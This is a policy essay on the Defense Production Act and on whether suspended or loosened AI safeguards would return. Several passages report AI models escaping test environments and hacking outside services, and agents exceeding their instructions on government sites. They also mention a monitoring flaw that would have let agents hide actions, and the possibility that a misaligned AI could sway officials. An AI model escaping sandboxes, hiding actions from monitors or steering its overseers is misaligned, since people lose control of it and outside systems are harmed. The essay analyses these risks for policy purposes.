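H.R. 7688, a bill to renew the Defense Production Act until 30 September 2031, would bring part of the Act closer to its original purpose. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the president could use Title I only to address a national emergency or natural disaster he had declared, or a public health emergency determined by the health secretary. But dozens of emergencies are already in force under the National Emergencies Act, and the president would only have to show that an order addressed one of them.

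The condition may also cover less than the summary suggests. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it appears in a subsection that currently limits only the control of "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An order to a single AI company to supply the Pentagon on new terms doesn't obviously control a civilian market, so a court could decide that it needs no declared emergency. One small change in the bill would clearly apply to such an order. The president could use Title I only when it is "necessary" for national defence, and no longer when it is "appropriate" but not necessary.

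Some of the bill's other limits are firmer. The government could control general civilian distribution of a material for only a year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that it was essential. Subsidies would have a similar limit. The government couldn't buy shares that would bring its holding in a company to 15 per cent or more. The bill would also abolish the waivers that presidents have used to avoid the conditions on Title III, but it would drop the requirement for an act of Congress above the spending threshold.

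The same bill would make safety exemptions easier by letting the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the purchase of critical technologies and minerals, or permits for the plants needed to produce them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill doesn't specify which regulations are relevant or which permits the president could waive. A rule protecting a river from a mine might qualify, and so might a test that the Pentagon requires before it buys software. The bill sets a one-year limit on controlling a civilian market but apparently no comparable limit on waiving a rule. If the argument about visibility is right, the stricter time limit applies to the measure that people would be more likely to notice anyway.

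### The December deadline

Congress extended the Act to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from early August, changed the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the signed law extended. The Senate passed the package by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

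Those votes are poor evidence of support for the Act itself, as they are for the cyber threat-sharing law, which the same package extended. The Act's extension was one sentence in a law that also covered flood insurance, highways, veterans' benefits and the definition of hemp.

Congress returned from its Thanksgiving break on 30 November with no agreement on what to do after 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap looked inevitable, and that the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. Some Democrats wanted to withhold their votes unless the bill restricted money for the war with Iran. The next extension of the Defense Production Act may therefore depend on the dispute over that war.

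H.R. 7688 also faces a deadline. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* reports that a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, after elections in which Democrats gained 47 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. If the bill hasn't become law by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again. If the Act itself lapses on 11 December, the president will lose the power to issue new priority orders under Title I, but the liability shield will remain in force.

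## AI safeguards relaxed so far, and whether they came back

By December 2026 no government appeared to have suspended an AI safeguard under a declared emergency. The Pentagon came closest in its dispute with Anthropic. Companies and legislators have loosened or postponed other safeguards, but they mostly cited competition or unfinished preparations and rarely promised to bring the old rule back. Most of these cases therefore aren't strictly emergency measures, but they are the closest examples so far.

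| Safeguard | Change | Reason given | End date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Dropped in February 2026 | Rivals might not pause | None | Still absent from the July 2026 version |
| OpenAI's safeguard requirements | Since April 2025, OpenAI may lower them if a rival's are weaker | A rival could raise the risk for everyone | None | No announced use |
| OpenAI's tracking of persuasion risks | Ended in April 2025 | Didn't fit its criteria for severe harm | None | Partly back in May 2026 |
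| EU duties for high-risk AI | Postponed in July 2026 | Technical standards weren't ready | December 2027 and August 2028 | Still postponed |
| US federal rules that hinder AI products | Waivers proposed in September 2025 | Innovation and competition with China | Two years, renewable up to ten | Apparently not law |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous AI capabilities, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would need. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

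The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but removed the safeguard because it thinks the situation likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

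Whether the argument works depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and a less careful rival's add 2. If Anthropic pauses and the rival speeds up until its models add 3.5 points, the total rises from 3 to 3.5. If the rival's models add only 2.5, the total falls to 2.5. Nobody knows which outcome is more likely, and a company that would lose revenue by pausing has a reason to believe the first.

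Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case Anthropic will at least match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case people worry about most. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases, but it did not commit to doing so. Anthropic itself decides which situation it is in, and expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

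Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a report on the risks of its models, published every three to six months. The report must describe noteworthy changes to the company's protections, including temporary ones, so outsiders have some chance of noticing when a safeguard is removed. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals are creating anyway, the chief executive, the board and a separate trust must all approve the report. These checks are useful, but neither would stop the company as the old pledge was supposed to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the change, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

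Anthropic had loosened other safeguards before the pledge. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards didn't have to cover theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on the few employees who could steal a model. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change about a week before it first applied the standard to a new model. As with the COVID-19 waivers, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was acting on what it had learned or on what was convenient, and none of these changes had an end date.

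### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

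OpenAI's clause is better drafted than many government waivers, since it has a defined trigger, requires public notice and limits how far the safeguards can fall. But it has no end date. If the rival whose release triggered it withdrew its model a year later, the clause wouldn't explicitly require OpenAI to restore its earlier safeguards.

The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks if several companies reason the same way. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a severe attack to 10 per cent, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could plausibly call its own addition immaterial, but six of them would add three points.

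OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any use of the clause, which probably still stands. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used the framework to classify the company's Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the framework's 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had promised in August 2026 to develop the framework further, but no replacement appears to have come out by December.

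Rivals' models could also lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without formally invoking the clause or announcing the change. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisory group is supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If that risk is already high, the group might require less.

The same 2025 revision removed the only safeguard in the table that has since partly returned. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that its models could manipulate people on a large scale, as one of the framework's main categories. It said the risk didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would handle it through usage rules and monitoring. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. "Harmful manipulation"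 is one of its four risk categories, but there is no firm test for it. OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Legal requirements seem to have brought the category back, since OpenAI hadn't restored it to its voluntary framework.

How quickly OpenAI could restore other lapsed tests would depend on its staff. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

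### A European law postponed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, for example software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. These duties were to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

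The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready and that many member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for European business. None of these reasons involved an emergency. The delay has little direct effect on frontier AI, because the Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

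The high-risk duties had never applied, so Europe didn't lose experienced inspectors by postponing them. The new dates are fixed, and the duties will begin unless the EU passes another law to delay them. The institutional view therefore implies that they will take effect. But legislators have already moved the dates once, and companies that haven't prepared may reasonably hope for another delay.

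Even if the new dates hold, the delay will have some lasting effects. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. A recruitment tool first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable. Under the new one, which delays the duties by 16 months, it can stay exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, which may not happen for many years.

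### A proposal for American waivers

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that stood in the way of an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks and how it planned to reduce them. Cruz presented the bill as a way to speed up innovation and keep the United States ahead of China.

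Each waiver would last two years, and officials could renew it four times. If a company had a 90 per cent chance of getting each renewal, it would have about a 66 per cent chance (0.9^4) of keeping the waiver for the full ten years. As with American national emergencies, Congress wouldn't have to vote on the renewals. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill.

### An Olympic experiment that outlived the Olympics

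A French law of May 2023 gave the authorities a new power over the public. As an experiment connected with the 2024 Paris Olympics, they could use AI to analyse video from surveillance cameras at large events. The software could look for eight kinds of incident, such as an abandoned bag or a crowd surge, but the law banned facial recognition.

The experiment was originally due to end on 31 March 2025, almost seven months after the Paralympics closed. An official evaluation found that the software worked unevenly, detecting people in closed-off areas better than abandoned luggage. Parliament voted for an extension anyway, as part of a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck the extension down because it had too little to do with the rest of that law.

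The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. The experiment would then end more than three years after the Paris Games and just over two years before the Winter Games, when ministers would have an obvious reason to ask for more time. The case fits Higgs's account well, although the Games weren't a crisis. The power lapsed for a while, but mixed results didn't discourage its supporters, and they used another event to justify it.

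### Too little time to tell

The oldest AI relaxation described here dates from October 2024, so the record covers little more than two years. Britain took nine years after the Second World War to end food rationing, and few people in 1947 could have known whether rationing would last.

If every relaxed AI safeguard eventually comes back, at a steady rate that restores half of them within five years, one dropped in February 2026 would have about an 89 per cent chance of still being absent in December 2026. One dropped in October 2024 would have about a 74 per cent chance of still being absent then. The lack of restorations so far is therefore almost as likely if all these safeguards will return as if none will.

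The sample is also very small, and it leaves out anything a company relaxed without publishing the change. It includes no safeguard that a government suspended in a declared emergency, so it can't be used to estimate how long such a suspension would last. At most, it shows that companies can loosen their rules without an emergency.

### When a crisis made the rules stricter

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting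 that work resume.

OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, paused some training and testing that summer and resumed most of it within weeks.

As conditions for resuming, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model, and automatic monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools during training or evaluation. Staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Before restarting the largest run,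 the company wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, meaning evidence that its models behaved as intended, but it didn't say how much would be enough.

The new controls didn't prevent another incident. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the pause to separate incidents in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

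OpenAI resumed training frontier AI models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it over security concerns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training, but didn't announce the restart until 23 October.

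The length of a pause, even one as short as eleven days, is a poor measure of how seriously a company takes safety. An airline that grounds its aircraft to replace a cracked part should fly them again once it has replaced the part. A company with weak resolve might instead restart with a fault it knew about, or quietly relax the condition it had announced.

OpenAI's published condition for resuming training was its own confidence, which is hard to check. No outsider appears to have confirmed the repairs before training resumed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI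 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The September incident also raises doubts about the August restart. OpenAI may have resumed too early, or a few weeks of checking may never be enough to find every configuration error in a large computer system.

The pauses ended, but some of the rules that came with them have stayed. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should run without live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or release. The company had also held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

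This resembles Higgs's ratchet on a small scale, and it is just as hard to say what would have happened without the crisis. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted the summer's measures were part of a broader tightening as models improved, not simply a reaction to the breach. The new rules have been in force for only a few months. Monitoring on this scale is expensive, and OpenAI's clause about rivals might let it cut back if a competitor released a dangerous model with less protection.

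Anthropic's behaviour since February is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of its policy change, because it paused work within months of dropping its pledge to pause. It has also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and says it did so independently of any safety incident, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But these pauses were short, and its main rival also slowed down for part of the year. Neither company has yet shown that it would stop for many months while a competitor kept going.

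Both companies now say they want common rules. OpenAI complains that its pause was costly and that it couldn't know whether other labs were applying comparable standards. It has proposed shared limits on model capabilities that companies could exceed only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Binding limits would remove much of the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

OpenAI would let the limits change as confidence in safety techniques grows, so somebody would need to judge when relaxing them was justified. It hasn't settled who would enforce the limits. It favours basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them.

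## Whether relaxed AI safeguards would be harder to restore

Suppose a government fears that a rival power is about to overtake it in AI, and suspends its AI safeguards for twelve months. During that year, the country's three leading AI companies can release models without the usual tests, skip incident reports, relax their security and train models past the points where they would normally stop. The armed forces can use the models for anything lawful. Ministers promise to restore the old rules afterwards. There is no precedent for this, so a forecast of whether the rules will return has to rely on arguments about how AI differs from chemical plants and vaccines, and on a few related events of 2026.

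People who worry about this often say that the change would be "locked in". Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could shape the distant future, borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Something becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. If the suspension cut the chance of having a safeguard in ten years from 60 per cent to 2, that would be lock-in, whereas a cut to 50 would do some harm without locking anything in. The essay adds that a society can stay in one state because the people in power never choose to change it, even though they could. A government can't recall a stolen model, but it can bring back a test at any time, so for most safeguards the doubt is about whether it would choose to.

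### Reasons to expect that they wouldn't return

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that once weights are available for download, nobody can roll back all the copies. Developers can still look for misuse indirectly by putting watermarks in a model's output or fingerprints in the model itself, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that both are harder to sustain once other people control the model.

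This loss is permanent, but it happens only if someone releases or steals the weights during the year. If relaxed security raised the chance of theft from 2 per cent to 10, the weights would probably still not be stolen. If they were, restoring the security rule would protect only later models. The harm from a stolen model also depends on what it can do. Its ability to break into software should lose value as companies fix the flaws it can find, whereas instructions for growing a dangerous virus would stay useful for much longer.

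A technology race also has no formal end. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that emergency powers were limited in the past mainly because emergencies ended. He thinks AI removes that limit because it keeps giving adversaries new ways to attack, and because competition with China "could easily become a permanent emergency". He imagines a cyberattack on the power grid that ends in 48 hours, after which officials never switch off the monitoring they set up in response.

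He is right that nobody will sign a peace treaty in a technology race, but he is mostly describing emergency controls, and the attack is hypothetical. Open-ended emergencies also aren't new. The American one over Iran has lasted since 1979. The race makes it harder to say when an emergency has ended, but that matters less if the suspension has a fixed end date.

Users may come to depend on the unrestricted system. When the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's Claude within six months, Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some were slow to comply and others prepared to resume using it after the dispute. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) said the model was already widely embedded in military platforms. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, technicians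 can swap models on a classified network in minutes, but retraining the people who rely on them takes much longer.

This is good evidence that military users get attached to a model, but weaker evidence that they get attached to having no limits. The users who resisted were defending a product whose maker objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Most of them presumably wrote reports or analysed data, and restoring those two limits wouldn't have affected their work. Dependence would be a bigger obstacle to restoring limits for a unit that had spent the year building its operations around an autonomous weapon.

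People can also lose the skills they would need to work without the system. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a society that has fully delegated a skill to AI can't recover it through policy alone. In that model, fairly small amounts of compulsory practice preserve much of the skill. An army probably wouldn't forget how to choose targets without AI in twelve months, but it might if officials kept renewing the suspension.

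*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a formal model to make a similar argument about civil servants. In the model, safeguards come first, agencies then adopt AI under pressure to be more efficient, and a new government later inherits the arrangement. To make AI decisions legally defensible, the agencies need a stable procedure that passes or flags each one, and officials can learn from experience what passes. Temporary pressure to adopt AI can leave later governments with workflows that they can't easily unwind. If that is right, a twelve-month surge in government use of AI could outlast the order that caused it, and officials might get better at passing whatever review remained. The model does not show how often this happens.

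Safety staff could also leave if they had no testing to do. Even if everyone stayed, their tests would become outdated. If a company releases a new model every four months, testers who resume work after a year will face a model three generations newer than the last one they examined, and their old tests may be too easy to reveal anything.

### Each side waits for the other

The two governments might both prefer to restore their safeguards and still not do it. In a simple game with invented scores, each government gets 3 points if both restore them and 2 if neither does. A government that restores them alone gets 0, and one that holds out while its rival restores them gets 2.5. Neither government therefore gains by holding out if it knows the other will restore. But if p is the chance that the rival restores its safeguards, restoring is worth an average of 3p points and waiting is worth 2.5p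 + 2(1 − p). Restoring is better only if p is above 0.8. A government that is 70 per cent sure of its rival will wait, and so will the rival if it is equally unsure.

American leaders already cite the AI race as a reason to limit any slowdown. When President Trump was asked in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Dario Amodei, who had just called for a slower pace, also said the United States could slow down only to the extent that China wouldn't catch up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts".

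The American lead over China is large enough to allow some safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Suppose the United States restored a 90-day review before release and China had no such review. If American companies could develop the next model while reviewers tested the last one, the lead would shrink once, to about three and a half months. If each model had to wait for the previous review to finish, the lead would be gone by the third release. The article, whose author would accept a slowdown, also argues that Chinese companies couldn't keep up without American help, so tighter limits on that help might give the United States more time.

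Governments can also raise p by learning more about each other. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends continuing technical exchanges between experts and setting up back-channels between decision-makers before a crisis. In a newspaper column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. If American officials believed this, they would have less reason to wait.

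### Could the AI influence the decision?

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Some researchers argue that if officials relied on such a system while safeguards were suspended, it might influence their decision about whether to restrict it again. This argument has no counterpart in the history of rationing or hazardous waste.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes how a misaligned system could gradually reshape an organisation's decisions through thousands of small changes that looked natural and beneficial. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that no deliberate scheme is necessary. Companies already oppose some AI regulation to protect their profits, and as AI becomes more valuable, people and institutions will have stronger reasons to use influence in one area to gain it in another. Anthropic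 has assessed the first possibility. According to METR's review (2026), the company's report on its Opus 4.6 model considers eight risks, including "decision sabotage within major governments".

There doesn't seem to be a recorded case of an AI system changing a government's decision about that system's safeguards. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, which shows that models sometimes exceed their limits, but persuading a cabinet is very different. In its pilot report on the models it had deployed by summer 2025, Anthropic put the overall risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company was judging its own products, which were older and less capable than today's. A later Anthropic risk report counts security and monitoring among the measures that reduce the risk, and a suspension might remove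 them.

Rozenshtein has a simpler worry, that a president's own AI systems might soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. This could go wrong even if the systems were not misaligned. An official who asked a system to watch for signs of the rival's progress would receive them steadily, and might never ask it for signs that the danger had passed. A government could easily address both worries by having people write the assessment of whether to end the suspension without help from the systems it covers.

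### Reasons to expect a quick return

A chemical plant lasts for decades, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. If a suspended test resumed after twelve months, the next model would have to pass it, and a year later relatively few people might still be using the untested ones. Companies would also have less money sunk in any one model than a factory owner has in a production line, so by Coate and Morris's reasoning they should fight less hard to keep the exemption.

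But earlier decisions still affect a new release. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, and that their choices then become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies this idea to AI and suggests that early technical and governance choices can leave lasting traces in later models. For example, a company might train its next model partly on the output of the unrestricted one. The contracts and users' habits would carry over too.

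Many AI safeguards are software or procedures, which companies can restore without rebuilding anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whoever hosts a closed model can update it for every user at once. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that a single US government decision in June 2026 made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The law firm Spencer Fane explains in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that officials used export control powers against Anthropic and then negotiated the return of its technology in exchange for commitments.

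The June shutdown was an emergency control on AI, and it ended in less than three weeks. That counts against the idea that every emergency measure on AI becomes permanent. But Anthropic was losing customers every day, so it had a strong reason to get its models back online. In the twelve-month case, the companies would benefit from the exemption and would not lose customers over a missing test, so they would have less reason to want it to end.

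Safeguards should also be easier to restore at three companies than at thousands of factories. A government could send a team to each company and find out within weeks which tests were running again. However, a small number of companies can also negotiate with the government in private. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was secretly working out safety measures with companies, while members of Congress criticised its approach as ad hoc. In May, Trump had been about to sign an order creating a voluntary government review of advanced models for up to 90 days before release. According to REVERA's *White House Pulls Draft AI Safety Executive Order*, the White House cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Sacks and several chief executives consulted the Oval Office.

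The summer's break-ins evidently changed what AI companies did much faster than they changed President Trump's position. After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and in September both companies' chief executives called for regulation. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Trump rejected calls for AI regulation in his speech to the UN General Assembly that month. During a confrontation with a rival power, he might also blame the rival for an accident and cite it as a reason to continue the suspension.

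### Six safeguards compared

The answer depends heavily on which safeguard the government suspends.

| Safeguard | What restoration needs | What cannot be undone | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | New contract terms and a way to check how officials use the model | Operations already carried out | British workshop customs, suspended in 1915 and restored in 1919 |
| Pre-release tests | Testers, and tests that suit the current models | Harm from untested models | Examinations before remote prescribing, waived in 2020; a weaker rule starts in 2027 |
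| Reporting duties | A deadline and an office that reads the reports | Gaps in the record | EPA pollution monitoring, waived for five months in 2020 |
| Security of weights | Protected computers and vetted staff | Copies that others already hold | Waste rules at Oak Ridge, enforced from 1984, after the mercury had escaped |
| Halts on training | A clear trigger and someone with the power to stop a run | Models trained in the meantime | Truck drivers' hours, waived for 31 months from 2020 |
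| Liability | An end to the shield | Lost claims for earlier harm | COVID-19 vaccine shield, due to end in 2024 and now in 2029 |

Reporting duties look easiest to restore. Companies would have to fill in forms again, but few would have reorganised their business around not having to report.

Usage limits are easy to put back into a contract but hard to check. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data, so it can't see what officials do with its model, and legislatures often lack access too. British unions had members on the factory floor who could see whether the old customs were back. If an intelligence agency kept using a model for mass surveillance after the limit returned, perhaps nobody outside the agency would know. The Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off*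 warns that procurement practice could become precedent. If it does, officials might treat unrestricted use as a normal term of every later contract.

A halt on AI training would be harder to restore than the limit on truck drivers' hours. Drivers who worked past that limit in 2021 didn't become permanently faster, so it had the same effect when it came back. A company that trains past a halt condition keeps the more capable model and what it learned from building it. When the rule returned, the company would already be at a higher level of capability and would argue that the old threshold was out of date.

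The United States also has little law on halting AI systems that it could restore. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that no American legal instrument specific to AI provides an institutional process for stopping a running system, and that the voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies in September doesn't mention halts. The suspended rules would therefore mostly be the companies' own promises, which they can rewrite without a vote. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a bill, the Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to be able to shut down their models and to report each shutdown within 15 days. Companies that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

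The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants British ministers to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. The powers are meant to make AI safer, but unless the law says otherwise, a minister might also use them to make a company skip a test, much as the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove Anthropic's limits.

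Liability could return on a fixed date, but only for harm that happens afterwards. The terms would also have to restore it for models already on sale. Otherwise, as with existing reactors under the Price-Anderson Act, every model released during the emergency would stay protected until its owner withdrew it.

### Terms that would make a return likelier

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that governments should treat AI policies as provisional and, from the start, build in ways to revise or reverse them. The older cases suggest four terms that the government should accept before it begins a twelve-month suspension.

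The first is a written list of the suspended rules, like the records that British unions could use in 1919. An AI list would need to name each test, the score that would have blocked a release, the last model tested and the team responsible. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" for each model before releasing it, and afterwards report any event that weakened one of its claims. If companies had to keep writing these documents during the emergency, the government would know at the end of the year what the companies had believed about each untested model.

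The rules should also return automatically on a calendar date. Britain's Coronavirus Act had such a date, whereas Maine's wartime exemption ran until "the declaration of peace", a condition that would be even worse for a technology race. The date should apply to models already in use as well as new ones, so that companies don't rush out releases just before the deadline. Ministers could still abolish a rule separately, as they did with the second doctor's signature before cremations, but they would have to do it openly.

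The government should pay the testers and inspectors to keep working throughout the suspension, so that it doesn't run short of qualified staff, as the Energy Department did after it accepted the waste law. During an AI emergency, testers could examine each model without the power to delay it. They would keep their skills and update their tests, and their results would show whether the suspended rule would have caught anything. If companies object that this takes up scarce computing power, the government could test only the most capable models.

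Finally, an outside body should decide whether the emergency is over. The border emergency of 2019 continued because the president who had declared it could veto Congress's votes to end it. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, warns that leaders who want to rule by decree may be unable to resist exploiting or inventing crises. The suspension of safeguards should end on schedule unless a body with no role in running the AI race or selling the models agrees to extend it. Its members would need security clearances, which the Energy Department promised to environmental inspectors after the Rocky Flats raid. They might also misjudge the rival and refuse an extension the country needed. The legislature could then pass a new suspension with its own end date.

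None of these terms would recover a stolen model, so the government should exempt the security of model weights from the suspension. It would have little reason to relax that security anyway, since the rival it fears is also the one most likely to steal the weights.
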